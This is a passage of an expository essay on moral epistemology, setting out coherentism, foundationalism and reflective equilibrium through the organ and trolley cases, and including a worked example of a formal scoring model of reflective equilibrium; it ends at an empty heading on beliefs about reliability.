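# Can coherence justify moral judgements, and do they need intuitive anchors?

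## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral epistemology is the study of whether people can know, or at least reasonably believe, that some acts are right and others wrong. One of its central disputes is about coherence, the way a person's beliefs agree with and support one another. People often defend a moral judgement by showing that it fits with others they hold, such as a principle that covers the case or their judgement of a similar case. Critics reply that a set of judgements can fit together and still be wrong, and some conclude that at least a few judgements must have support of their own. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified only by how well it coheres with the believer's other beliefs. Most philosophers who study knowledge in general reject it. Moral epistemology is probably the only field where it is widely accepted, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of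 Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*.

### Three judgements that conflict

Many people find each of these judgements plausible when they meet it alone:

- The organ verdict: it is wrong to kill a patient so that his organs save five others.
- The trolley verdict: it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.
- The numbers principle: one ought always to save the greater number.

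The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She asked why we approve of his steering towards the one and yet refuse to kill people for "spare parts". The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the organ case its familiar form. A surgeon has five dying patients: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and he declines to give up his life for them. Everybody she asked, Thomson reports, thought that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. (She was reporting conversations, not a survey.)

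The numbers principle and the organ verdict contradict each other. If the surgeon operates, five people live and one dies; if he does not, one lives and five die. The numbers principle therefore implies that he ought to operate. But according to the organ verdict, operating is wrong, and what a person ought to do cannot be wrong. The numbers principle is consistent with the trolley verdict, since it allows the driver to turn. But the trolley verdict rules out one easy replacement for the principle, the rule "never kill one person to save five", which fits the organ verdict but would forbid the driver to turn.

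One way to remove the conflict is to permit the surgeon to operate. Act utilitarians, who judge each act by its outcome, can do this. But the Prindle Institute's *The Transplant Scenario in Fiction and Film* presents the case as a problem for their theory, because most people are so sure that the surgeon would be a villain.

Foot kept both verdicts and looked for a limit on the numbers principle. She considered the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm that a person may not aim at is sometimes permissible as a foreseen side effect. She had once thought the arguments for it conclusive but came to prefer a distinction between negative duties, such as the duty not to injure, and positive duties, such as the duty to bring aid. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. Someone who kills a man for his organs injures one person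 to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

Thomson found a gap in this. Suppose the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw the switch. If the bystander does nothing, he merely lets five die, and if he throws the switch, he kills one. His choice has the same structure as the surgeon's, yet Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch. She then considered whether the difference is that the surgeon uses the young man, while the bystander does not use the man on the side track. Her test was to imagine that the one person had vanished just beforehand. The surgeon could then save nobody, while the bystander could still save his five. But she also described a loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them, so the bystander does need him. Thomson could not believe that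 an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, so she did not think the test could be the whole explanation.

More than twenty years later, Thomson resolved the problem differently, by giving up the verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstructs her argument, in which the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to make that sacrifice, but if he would refuse to make it, he cannot decently impose it on someone else. Even if he would make it, the man on the side track has not consented, and the bystander has the permissible alternative of doing nothing. If the bystander may not turn the trolley, the earlier idea that killing is worse than letting die explains both his case and the surgeon's. Shaver objects that a person too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives should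 still blacken someone else's toenail if that would save them. Unwillingness to make a sacrifice oneself may therefore reveal a bad character without making it wrong to impose that sacrifice on someone else.

One can also doubt that numbers matter at all. Thomson suspects that the philosopher John Taurek would have the driver flip a coin.

Each of these people has resolved the original contradiction, but they disagree about what the surgeon, the driver or the bystander may do. Consistency requires changing at least one of the three judgements but doesn't determine which.

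### Three claims about coherence

Suppose Anna follows Foot in keeping both verdicts and restricting the numbers principle, while Ben keeps the principle in full and accepts that the surgeon ought to operate. Both have thought the matter through, and each has a coherent set of moral beliefs. Philosophers have given three accounts of what Anna and Ben have gained by this, and discussions of coherence often fail to distinguish these accounts.

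The boldest claim is that coherence makes moral judgements true. On this truth claim, Anna's judgement is true if it belongs to a suitably coherent system, and it doesn't have to match anything further. If Ben's system is just as coherent, a defender of the claim has to explain how both can be right about the same operation, or find some way in which one of the systems falls short.

The more modest evidence claim is that coherence is a sign of truth. Something else may make a judgement true, but judgements that fit together are more likely to be true than they would be if they did not. At most one of Anna and Ben is right about the surgeon, and the question is whether the coherence of their beliefs helps indicate which.

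According to the reasonableness claim, coherence makes it reasonable to hold a judgement. Anna and Ben could then both be reasonable even though one of them is mistaken. This is possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) notes, a justified belief, unlike knowledge, can be false.

Modern coherence theorists mostly defend the reasonableness claim, and many also defend the evidence claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, few accept the truth claim; the rest hold that a belief is true if it corresponds to the facts, or they take the notion of truth for granted. Whether the reasonableness claim can hold without the evidence claim depends on what "reasonable" means. The same entry defines a justified belief as one properly held for the sake of believing the truth, and on that definition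 it is hard to see how coherence could justify a belief without being any guide to truth. The encyclopedia's entry on moral scepticism allows a looser sense, in which moral beliefs might be justified in a way unrelated to truth.

The truth claim also depends on what moral truth is. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Constructivism is the view that moral claims, when true, are true because they follow from a suitable standpoint or procedure of valuing agents.

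### Consistency and coherence

Judgements are consistent when they don't contradict one another. They are coherent when they also support one another, either by explaining one another or by making one another more probable. A person could drop the numbers principle and keep only the organ and trolley verdicts. These verdicts would be consistent, because they concern different acts and never contradicted each other. But they would not be very coherent, because nothing would explain why the surgeon must hold back when the driver may act. Foot's distinction between injury and aid is meant to explain this difference.

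Philosophers have tried to say exactly what mutual support amounts to. A. C. Ewing, writing in 1934, required every belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others taken together. Hardly any ordinary set of beliefs passes. The Stanford entry on coherentism gives the example of three beliefs about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum of money the next day. They plainly belong together, though no two of them entail the third. C. I. Lewis, in 1946, replaced entailment with probability. A set is coherent in his sense (his own word was "congruent") when each member is more probable given all the others than it is without them. If A, B and C stand for the three beliefs about John, the condition for A is

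P(A | B and C) > P(A),

and the corresponding inequalities must hold for B and for C. The gun and the money make it likelier that John was at the scene, so the robbery beliefs pass this test.

Laurence BonJour, whose book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is the best-known modern defence of coherentism, thought that no single concept would do. He proposed five criteria:

1. A system of beliefs is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
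2. It is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is. (It loses on this count if, for example, it includes a belief together with the belief that the first is very improbable.)
3. Inferential connections between its beliefs add to its coherence, and more so the more numerous and the stronger they are.
4. It is less coherent to the extent that it splits into parts with few inferential connections between them.
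5. Unexplained anomalies reduce its coherence.

Thomson's loop shows how the criteria apply to moral beliefs. Someone might explain the organ and trolley verdicts by a ban on using people, but agree with Thomson that the bystander may turn the trolley in the loop. If the ban has no exceptions, their beliefs are inconsistent and fail the first criterion. If it has exceptions but nothing explains why the loop should be one, the loop is an anomaly, and their beliefs are coherent but less so than they might be.

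BonJour gives little guidance on how to combine his criteria, so if one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, it is unclear which is more coherent overall. His third criterion also favours large systems simply because they have room for more connections. The Stanford entry suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs as a possible correction. Others want size to count. According to *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism* (2018), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that a moral belief is justified when it belongs to a set that is comprehensive as well as consistent and inferentially connected.

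### The regress of reasons

Why would anyone want coherence to do the work of justification at all? The usual answer begins with a sceptical argument that goes back to the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus. Somebody asks why it is wrong to cut up the young man, and Anna answers that it injures him in order to aid others. Asked why that is wrong, she offers another moral claim, and the same question arises about that one. The moral version in the Stanford entry on scepticism runs, slightly condensed, as follows:

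1. If a moral belief is justified, its justification comes either by inference from other beliefs or without inference.
2. No moral belief is justified without inference.
3. An inference can justify a moral belief only if at least one of its premises is moral.
4. A moral premise can justify a conclusion only if the believer is justified in believing that premise too.
5. So the reasons for any moral belief must either go on without end or come back to the belief they started from.
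6. Neither an endless chain nor a circle justifies anything.
7. So nobody is justified in any moral belief.

"Inference" has a broad meaning here. Anna need not work through the argument, as long as she has other beliefs from which she could draw the conclusion.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise, and philosophers have attacked nearly all of them. Moral naturalists try to derive moral conclusions from purely factual premises. Some contractarians start from norms of rationality and impariality that they take to be morally neutral. Some contextualists let a belief shared by a community serve as a premise even if nobody has justified it. Infinitists accept the endless chain, though hardly anyone defends this view for moral beliefs. The dispute over coherence mostly concerns three other replies.

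Foundationalism is the view that all justification ultimately rests on beliefs that are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. Its moral form is usually intuitionism. W. D. Ross, intuitionism's most influential classical defender, held that some moral propositions are self-evident, meaning that anyone who properly understands them thereby has justification for believing them. One example is that there is a duty to keep promises unless a stronger duty overrides it. Such foundations do not have to be certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* distinguishes strong foundationalists, who require basic beliefs to be infallible or beyond doubt, from modest ones, who require only that basic beliefs have enough justification for knowledge, even if later information could overturn them. A modest foundationalist might treat the organ verdict as basic and still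 consider arguments against it.

Coherentists appear to be defending circular reasoning, which looks hopeless because anyone who doubts the conclusion has as much reason to doubt the premise that restates it. BonJour replied in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to an entire system of beliefs, by virtue of its coherence, and only derivatively to single beliefs. On this view, the picture of reasons standing in a line is mistaken. A belief must itself cohere with the system to share in its justification, since an otherwise coherent system might contain a stray belief that fits with nothing else in it. A coherentist would defend the organ verdict by showing that it fits with other judgements, such as Foot's that one may not frame an innocent man to stop a riot, and with the distinction between injury and aid that explains them together.

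Weak foundationalism lies between these views. It holds that some beliefs have a little support of their own, which coherence can strengthen but not create. As BonJour described the position, this initial support is too weak for a belief to count as knowledge, or even to serve as a premise for others, until agreement with further beliefs strengthens it. The organ verdict and the verdict about the innocent man would then each start with a little support, and their agreement would strengthen both.

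Lewis compared coherence to the agreement of several witnesses in court, which can settle a case that none of them could have settled alone. Coherentists and weak foundationalists can both use the comparison, but they differ over whether each witness must be at least slightly credible for the agreement to count for anything. The boundary between the two views is not sharp, because many theorists who call themselves coherentists give a special role to some class of beliefs close to experience. According to the Stanford entry on coherentism, other philosophers often class these theorists as weak foundationalists, depending on how that role is understood.

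### Intuitions and considered judgements

If moral beliefs have starting points, the usual candidates are reactions to cases like the surgeon's. Philosophers call some of these reactions intuitions and some considered judgements. An intuition is a judgement that seems true to a person without her inferring it from anything else. A considered judgement is one she makes when informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, however she arrives at it. Many people's verdict on the surgeon is both. A flash of indignation at a rival may be an intuition but is hardly a considered judgement. Thomson's later verdict on the bystander is a considered judgement that she reached by argument, and it contradicts the intuition that she and most of her readers started with.

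An intuitive anchor is a moral judgement with some support that does not come from its fit with other beliefs. This support may be weak, and other considerations may override it. A judgement does not necessarily have such support just because it is immediate, or because the person who makes it is calm and well informed. Intuitionists such as Ross think that some moral judgements have a great deal of it, while weak foundationalists need only a little. On a strict coherentist view no judgement has any, so the organ verdict, however obvious it seems, can be justified only by its fit with other beliefs.

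## How judgements and principles are brought into agreement

Anna and Ben each began with conflicting judgements and revised them until those that remained fitted together. The American philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. The term can mean either the process of adjustment or the state of agreement it ends in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it. Anyone who tests a principle against examples, then either amends the principle or accepts a verdict that at first seemed wrong, is probably using it.

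### The steps of the method

The idea of reflective equilibrium is older than the term. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in the 1950s what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman granted that this was circular but called the circularity "virtuous".

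In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the same procedure to ethics, with moral judgements in place of inferences and moral principles in place of rules. The thinker starts with only her considered judgements. The father of one of the surgeon's five dying patients would have to discount his own view of the case because he has a stake in the answer. Rawls also let the thinker discard judgements she makes hesitantly.

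Each part of this filter has critics. Joseph Raz saw no reason to exclude hesitant judgements in advance, since the later steps will probably remove the weak ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who also feels, without much confidence, the appeal of equality and liberty. The filter would remove the judgements that might have corrected the others. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method after Rawls, noted that excluding judgements made while upset may already take sides on a moral question, since a person may be upset because she sees how bad an act is. David Lewis would admit any opinion, while Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath considered a stricter filter that admits only judgements that are already justified. Defenders of the method mostly reject that filter because they expect the process itself to settle which judgements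 are justified.

The thinker then looks for principles that fit and explain her filtered judgements and that extend to new cases. Rawls allowed starting judgements at every level of generality, not just judgements about particular cases, so the numbers principle can be one of them. A judgement is a view that somebody actually holds, while a principle is proposed to represent her views as a whole.

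The thinker's principles will almost certainly conflict with some of her judgements, and she can then revise either. For example, Foot revised the numbers principle, while act utilitarians revise their verdict on the organ case. The thinker continues until her principles and judgements agree, though new cases and arguments can upset this agreement.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow equilibrium, the thinker finds principles that match her initial judgements and makes only small corrections. Rawls and Daniels both described this version without endorsing it. Its weakness is easiest to see outside ethics. People who commit the gambler's fallacy think that a coin is "due" to land tails after a run of heads. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that such people could adopt a general rule that permits the fallacy, and that their rule and their inferences would then agree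 perfectly. Catherine Elgin replied that probability theory is also relevant, and that anyone with good reason to accept it has a reason to reject the rule.

A wide equilibrium brings in that kind of outside material. The thinker considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, moral or not, on subjects such as psychology, economics or what makes someone the same person over time. She may also use devices for choosing principles. The best known is Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will have. She might be more confident that this procedure is fair than she is in any particular principle. Anna would need to compare Foot's distinction between injury and aid with its rivals, answer Thomson's bystander and loop cases, and ask whether the distinction fits what she believes about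 action and responsibility. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider everything the ideal requires. He compared his own theory with only a few familiar alternatives and regarded that as progress towards the ideal.

Background theories help only if they bring support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how they can fail to. Suppose a woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and she adopts a principle of justice which says so. Asked for further support, she offers two background theories:

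- Nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice.
- Nobody is responsible for their choices, because everything people do is determined by prior causes.

Together these theories imply that nobody should be badly off at all. This supports her principle only if she has a reason to believe the theory about choice other than her original conviction that nobody should be very badly off. The other theory alone does not imply her principle, since it allows people to end up very badly off through their own choices.

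Daniels's independence constraint excludes this by requiring background theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgements the principle was meant to fit. Otherwise, he argued, a wide equilibrium offers nothing that the narrow one lacked. He compared moral principles with scientific generalisations. A generalisation may match every observation so far by accident, and scientists can test whether it is a real law by checking whether it fits with well-supported theories in related areas.

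Michael DePaul thought the constraint was unnecessary. He argued that someone who makes up her background theories from her moral judgements isn't following the method, and that a large enough range of cases would expose an accidental generalisation anyway. But the woman in the example need not be cheating, because in a large set of beliefs she could easily lose track of why she came to believe that nobody is responsible for their choices.

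### How much the starting judgements count

If every judgement is open to revision, it is unclear whether the starting judgements have any special standing. Rawls treated some of them as "provisional fixed points", including the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Conflict with one of these convictions counts against a principle, though the conviction could itself be revised. Rawls accepted that reflection might radically change a person's sense of justice.

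Elgin gives starting judgements a more definite role. An initially tenable commitment has a presumption in its favour, so a person needs a reason to give it up. She worries that the parts of a system might support one another only because of a "judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Commitments with some independent motivation tie the system to something outside itself. But she lets considerations with no initial tenability sometimes displace those that have it. If the organ verdict is initially tenable, on her view Ben needs a reason to abandon it, and he might find one in the numbers principle.

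DePaul's radical version gives starting judgements no priority over those that form later. A person may read Marx or Nietzsche, undergo something like a conversion, and end up with moral beliefs that are discontinuous with her old ones. If she finds the new beliefs convincing after full reflection, her having once thought otherwise is no reason to doubt them. Elgin also allows any starting judgement to be rejected, but gives it a small advantage until then.

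Some limit on revision seems necessary. Beisbart and Brun point out that without one, a person could trivially reach equilibrium by picking any theory she liked and adopting all its consequences. Their limit is that revisions must not change the subject. For example, a theory that denied that promises have any force would hardly be a theory of promises. This is a weak requirement, and Ben would satisfy it because he is still answering the question of when killing is wrong.

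### A score for equilibrium

These descriptions leave much to the thinker's discretion. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced them with rules that a computer can follow. Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences on some topic, their negations, and the logical relations between them all. At any moment the agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same pool. The theory must be consistent. Her commitments cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contradict each other in less obvious ways, as the organ verdict and the numbers principle do.

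Three measures, each between 0 and 1, determine how good her position is:

- Account (A) measures how closely her theory matches her commitments. It loses a full penalty point for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 of a point for every implication of the theory that she has not accepted.
- Systematicity (S) is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications.
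- Faithfulness (F) loses a point for every initial commitment that she has dropped or denied. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F,

where the three weights add up to 1. To calculate A and F, one divides the penalty points by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. For S, the number to square is (p − 1)/m, where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.

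The agent then improves her position in alternating steps. She first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats both steps, breaking ties at random, until neither step changes her position. The process must end, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many positions. But the final position may not be the best one available. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "full" equilibrium for a position that has the highest possible score and in which the agent accepts exactly what her theory implies.

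The model is officially one of narrow equilibrium, but its authors suggest that it could take account of background theories through the logical relations, by counting an argument as valid if it is valid given those theories.

### The surgeon's case with numbers

An invented example shows how the weights work. Suppose Anna and Ben start with the same five commitments: the organ verdict, the trolley verdict, the numbers principle, Foot's verdict that one may not frame an innocent man to stop a riot, and a lesser-killing principle, which says that someone who will kill people whatever he does may kill the smaller number. The pool also contains an injury principle, which neither has yet accepted and which says that one may not injure one person to aid others.

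The numbers principle implies the trolley verdict and the lesser-killing principle but contradicts the organ and riot verdicts. The injury principle implies the organ and riot verdicts. The lesser-killing principle implies the trolley verdict.

The arithmetic is easier with a variant of the score that leaves out the squaring. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested this variant alongside the original in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. We can use it to compare three end states.

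Ben takes the numbers principle as his whole theory and accepts everything it implies. He scores 1 on both account and systematicity. He denies two starting commitments, the organ and riot verdicts, so his faithfulness is 1 − 2/6, or 0.667.

Anna's theory combines the injury principle with the lesser-killing principle. It implies both verdicts about killing as well as the trolley verdict, and she gives up only the numbers principle. She scores 1 for account and 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, for faithfulness. Her systematicity score is also 0.833, because she needs two principles to imply six sentences.

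A third person, Carla, adopts Anna's theory but is unwilling to give up the numbers principle. Her faithfulness score is 1, but her account score falls to 0.833 because one of her commitments contradicts her theory.

The table gives their total scores under three invented sets of weights. The weight on account is always 0.4, so increasing the weight on faithfulness reduces the weight on systematicity by the same amount.

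| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Ben: drops the organ verdict | Anna: keeps it, drops the numbers principle | Carla: keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 | **0.967** | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 0.4 / 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.883 | **0.900** | 0.892 |
| 0.4 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.900 | **0.917** |

Anna's lead over Ben is (α_F − α_S)/6, so her consistent system, which keeps the organ verdict, scores higher than his only if faithfulness has more weight than systematicity. Carla's lead over Anna is (α_F − α_A)/6. Once faithfulness has more weight than account, the best position is Carla's, which is contradictory and therefore not an equilibrium. The original squared formula ranks the same person first in each row.

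Carla's result is a case of a more general result. An appendix to Freivogel and Cacean's report, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves that without squaring, every highest-scoring position is a full equilibrium if account outweighs faithfulness. If faithfulness outweighs account, every highest-scoring position keeps all the initial commitments, including any contradiction among them.

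The example also shows that the measure of faithfulness is crude, because it counts commitments without considering how firmly anyone holds them or how credible they are. Anna's position is more faithful than Ben's only because the starting list happens to include the riot verdict. Without that verdict on the list, each of them would give up one starting commitment, and Ben's position would score higher overall whenever systematicity has any weight. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would hold some commitments more firmly than others, and they say the model could easily include this.

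The method as described so far does not specify the weights. Its defenders might treat a particular balance as part of the method, let the balance vary with the topic, or leave it to the agent. If they leave it to the agent, the method gives little specific advice and can look arbitrary. Richard Brandt's old complaint was that reflective equilibrium is no more than a "re-shuffling" of a person's initial prejudices. Whether it is that conservative depends on how much weight faithfulness has.

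### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues first ran their model on a small network of seven sentences containing two rival principles. In one run, the agent began with one of the principles and three commitments that the other principle explained better. She eventually dropped her initial principle, which removed the contradiction. In another run, the two principles explained the starting commitments equally well, and a random choice decided which one she finished with.

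They then tried 500 random sets of starting commitments on the same network. In 95% of cases the process ended at a highest-scoring position, and 75% of those positions were full equilibria. With the original starting commitments and 500 random sets of weights, the figures were 88% and 65%.

The process can miss the best position because it changes the theory and the commitments one at a time. With weights of 0.5 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, Ben's position scores 0.967 and Anna's 0.917, but someone who follows the steps from their shared starting point stops at Anna's. Moving from there to Ben's position would require changing the theory and the commitments together, because changing either alone would lower the score.

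Larger tests were less encouraging. Freivogel and Cacean generated many random networks and varied the weights widely. *Full RE States* reports that only 9.3% of the original model's 458,147 stopping points were full equilibria, and the share fell as the pool of sentences grew. *Consistency* reports that about 46% of stopping points were free of contradiction when agents began with contradictory commitments, and that about 4% contained a new contradiction when agents began with consistent ones. These averages include many weightings that nobody would recommend, and Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the model performs because its behaviour depends heavily on the set-up.

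They also found a flaw in the measure of systematicity. Their chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness* explains that any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score, however little it implies. In the surgeon's case, the injury principle alone would score as well on systematicity as the numbers principle, though it implies nothing about the trolley.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the original model to test whether people who start from different judgements end up closer together. In one small illustration, the agent starts with three verdicts about trolley cases: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The available principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing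 someone. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and gives up the verdict on the bystander. Thomson reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

For the main experiment, Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks and gave each one two different sets of starting commitments. Of the 13,621 starting points from which the process reached at least one full equilibrium, about 77% led to exactly one, and the rest led to more than one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs, about 27%, reached the same one.

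Agreement did increase by a weaker standard. Among the pairs that reached full equilibria, the share whose two sets of commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Freivogel credits this mainly to systematicity, since relatively few theories imply a lot from a few principles. However, about 17% of the pairs that began compatible finished incompatible.

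Freivogel also tested the charge that "anything goes", by starting from every possible set of commitments in each of 30 networks. Typically, about 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different equilibria. So the method rules out most combinations of judgements. But in every network, each sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. If moral beliefs behave like these networks, then for any single verdict, including the one on the surgeon, somebody could reach the opposite by following the method perfectly from a different starting point.

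Freivogel replies that the agents in the model never meet. Real people who learn that others have reached a different equilibrium have a reason to reconsider their own. It is unclear whether this would lead them to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a whole community in which every agent was guaranteed to reach her own equilibrium. They still found that it was surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

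### Intuitions, coherentism and independent credibility

Beisbart and Brun argue that reflective equilibrium is neither a way of systematising intuitions nor a form of coherentism, though critics often attack it as one or the other. A starting commitment can come from memory, perception or a theory that the person worked out earlier, none of which is an intuition. Some intuitions, moreover, are not starting commitments. If Ben still feels the intuitive pull of the organ verdict but is convinced that it is false, he is no longer committed to it, so it should not enter the process. Beisbart and Brun allow that ethics in particular may turn out to need intuitions. It would then also need a background theory about how far to trust them, and that theory would need its own justification.

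They give two reasons against the coherentist reading. First, equilibrium requires more than consistency and mutual support, because the theory must also be systematic and serve the inquirer's other aims. Second, at least some commitments in the final state must have some credibility of their own, a point they find in Goodman's work as early as 1952. This makes the method a form of weak foundationalism, as Elgin also accepts, although most commentators have read it as coherentist.

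Critics object that holding a judgement does not make it credible. Beisbart and Brun reply that the credible commitments need not be the ones a person started with, since she may replace those with better ones. They also think that people can tell, imperfectly, which of their judgements deserve some trust, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume this. They do not say which moral judgements have independent credibility, leaving that to theories of particular sources, such as intuition or testimony.

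Beisbart and Brun also have an unusual kind of justification in mind. They tie it to understanding a subject through a theory, which can involve trading some accuracy for simplicity or ease of application, and they do not claim it is the kind that knowledge requires. Their defence still needs coherence to raise modest credibility to the level justification requires. They assume that it can, and leave the proof to formal work on probability.

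## Can coherence alone justify moral beliefs?

Beisbart and Brun think that reflective equilibrium justifies nothing unless some of a person's commitments have credibility of their own. Strict coherentists disagree. They think a person's moral beliefs can be justified even if none of them would have any support by itself.

David Brink, in *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology* (1989), defends coherentism about moral justification and combines it with moral realism. Earlier realists such as Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Ross seem to have become intuitionists because they accepted general arguments that justification must have foundations. Many later philosophers accepted the same arguments but found intuitionism mysterious, so they gave up moral realism. Brink thinks they were wrong to blame moral realism, because intuitionism is no less plausible than foundationalism about any other subject.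 If foundationalism is mistaken in general, moral realists don't need to be foundationalists about morality.

### The method and the theory

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1996), in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, separates the method of reflective equilibrium from the coherence theory of justification. The method is a way of working on one's beliefs, while the theory is an account of when the resulting beliefs are justified, and a person can accept either without the other. Sidgwick used a very similar method to find the basic principles of morality, but he thought that intuition justified them. Other philosophers value the method for moral reasons, because a person acts on a principle only if she accepts what it implies for other cases. The method may also be useful in practice, just as it is useful to require judges to give reasons for their decisions. Conversely, a coherentist might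 reject the method if deliberately aiming at coherence proved a poor way to achieve it.

So the popularity of reflective equilibrium is no evidence for coherentism. A coherentist has to show that justification consists in fit with other beliefs, and Sayre-McCord tries to show this for all beliefs. He thinks moral beliefs face special difficulties but are subject to the same standards as other beliefs.

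Sayre-McCord also distinguishes between a belief being justified for a person and the person being justified in holding it. Ben might have plenty of evidence for the numbers principle but believe it only because he enjoys shocking his friends. The principle would then be justified for Ben, but he would not be justified in believing it, because his evidence plays no part in why he does. Ben fails what Sayre-McCord calls the basing requirement. This requirement lets a coherentist criticise people even when their beliefs fit together.

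### Beliefs that need no positive reason

The regress argument assumes that one belief can justify another only if it is itself justified. Sayre-McCord distinguishes two senses of "justified". A belief is permissively justified when the person's evidence does not, on balance, count against it. It is positively justified when her evidence, on balance, counts in its favour. He takes a person's evidence to be the contents of her other beliefs.

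Sayre-McCord then argues that a belief needs only permissive justification to give positive support to another. Suppose Anna defends the organ verdict with the principle that one may not injure one person to aid others, and defends that principle with her verdict that one may not frame an innocent man to stop a riot. If she has no further reason for the riot verdict, but nothing she believes counts against it, the regress stops there. Sayre-McCord thus keeps the linear view of justification that BonJour had rejected, but allows the chain of reasons to end in a belief that Anna may hold without any positive reason for it.

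He insists that this isn't foundationalism, although it sounds like it. A foundational belief has a standing that does not come from its relations to other beliefs, whereas the riot verdict is permissively justified only because the rest of Anna's beliefs do not count against it.

A belief with no support may seem unable to support other beliefs. People have forebodings and superstitions that they have never found reason to reject, and these hardly seem fit to justify anything. Sayre-McCord replies that in the convincing examples, the person does have reason to reject them. For instance, a man who feels sure, yet again, that he is about to win the lottery has ample evidence that this feeling is worthless.

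Sayre-McCord also has a dilemma for foundationalists who say that only some unsupported beliefs can support others, for instance those that experience has caused in the right way. Two people could have exactly the same beliefs and reason from them identically, even though an evil demon is deceiving one of them. The victim's beliefs have the wrong causes, but she can't know that, and he finds it implausible that she is any less justified than the other person. If a believer does know whether a belief has the right cause, she has evidence for or against it, so it is no longer unsupported, and the same question arises about the belief that supplied the evidence.

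The dilemma is a problem for foundationalists, but it does not explain how justification can arise from beliefs that have none. Sayre-McCord appeals to the idea that a whole can have a value that none of its parts has alone. Beliefs with no positive justification in isolation might become positively justified together when they stand in the right evidential relations. He suggests that these relations come from ways of reasoning that tend to lead people towards the truth in the long run, given accurate information. But he admits that he has not argued that the mutual support people seek in reflective equilibrium is evidential support of this sort, and a weak foundationalist will say that this is the point in dispute.

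On Sayre-McCord's definition, a set of beliefs is minimally coherent if it is evidentially consistent, meaning that the evidence its members provide does not, on balance, count against any of them. It becomes more coherent as its members support one another more (connectedness) and as it takes in more beliefs (comprehensiveness). Because hardly anybody's beliefs as a whole are even minimally coherent, he looks for the most coherent subset of a person's beliefs and counts a belief as justified if it belongs there.

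Carla, who accepted Anna's theory but would not give up the numbers principle, is an example. Suppose her only relevant beliefs are the injury principle, the organ and riot verdicts, the lesser-killing principle, the trolley verdict and the numbers principle. She can make them consistent by dropping the numbers principle and keeping the other five. Or she can keep the numbers principle, the trolley verdict and the lesser-killing principle, and drop the other three. The two sets have about the same number of supporting connections, but the set of five is more comprehensive. By this standard, Carla's belief in the numbers principle is unjustified, even though she has some evidence for it.

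### Beliefs about reliability

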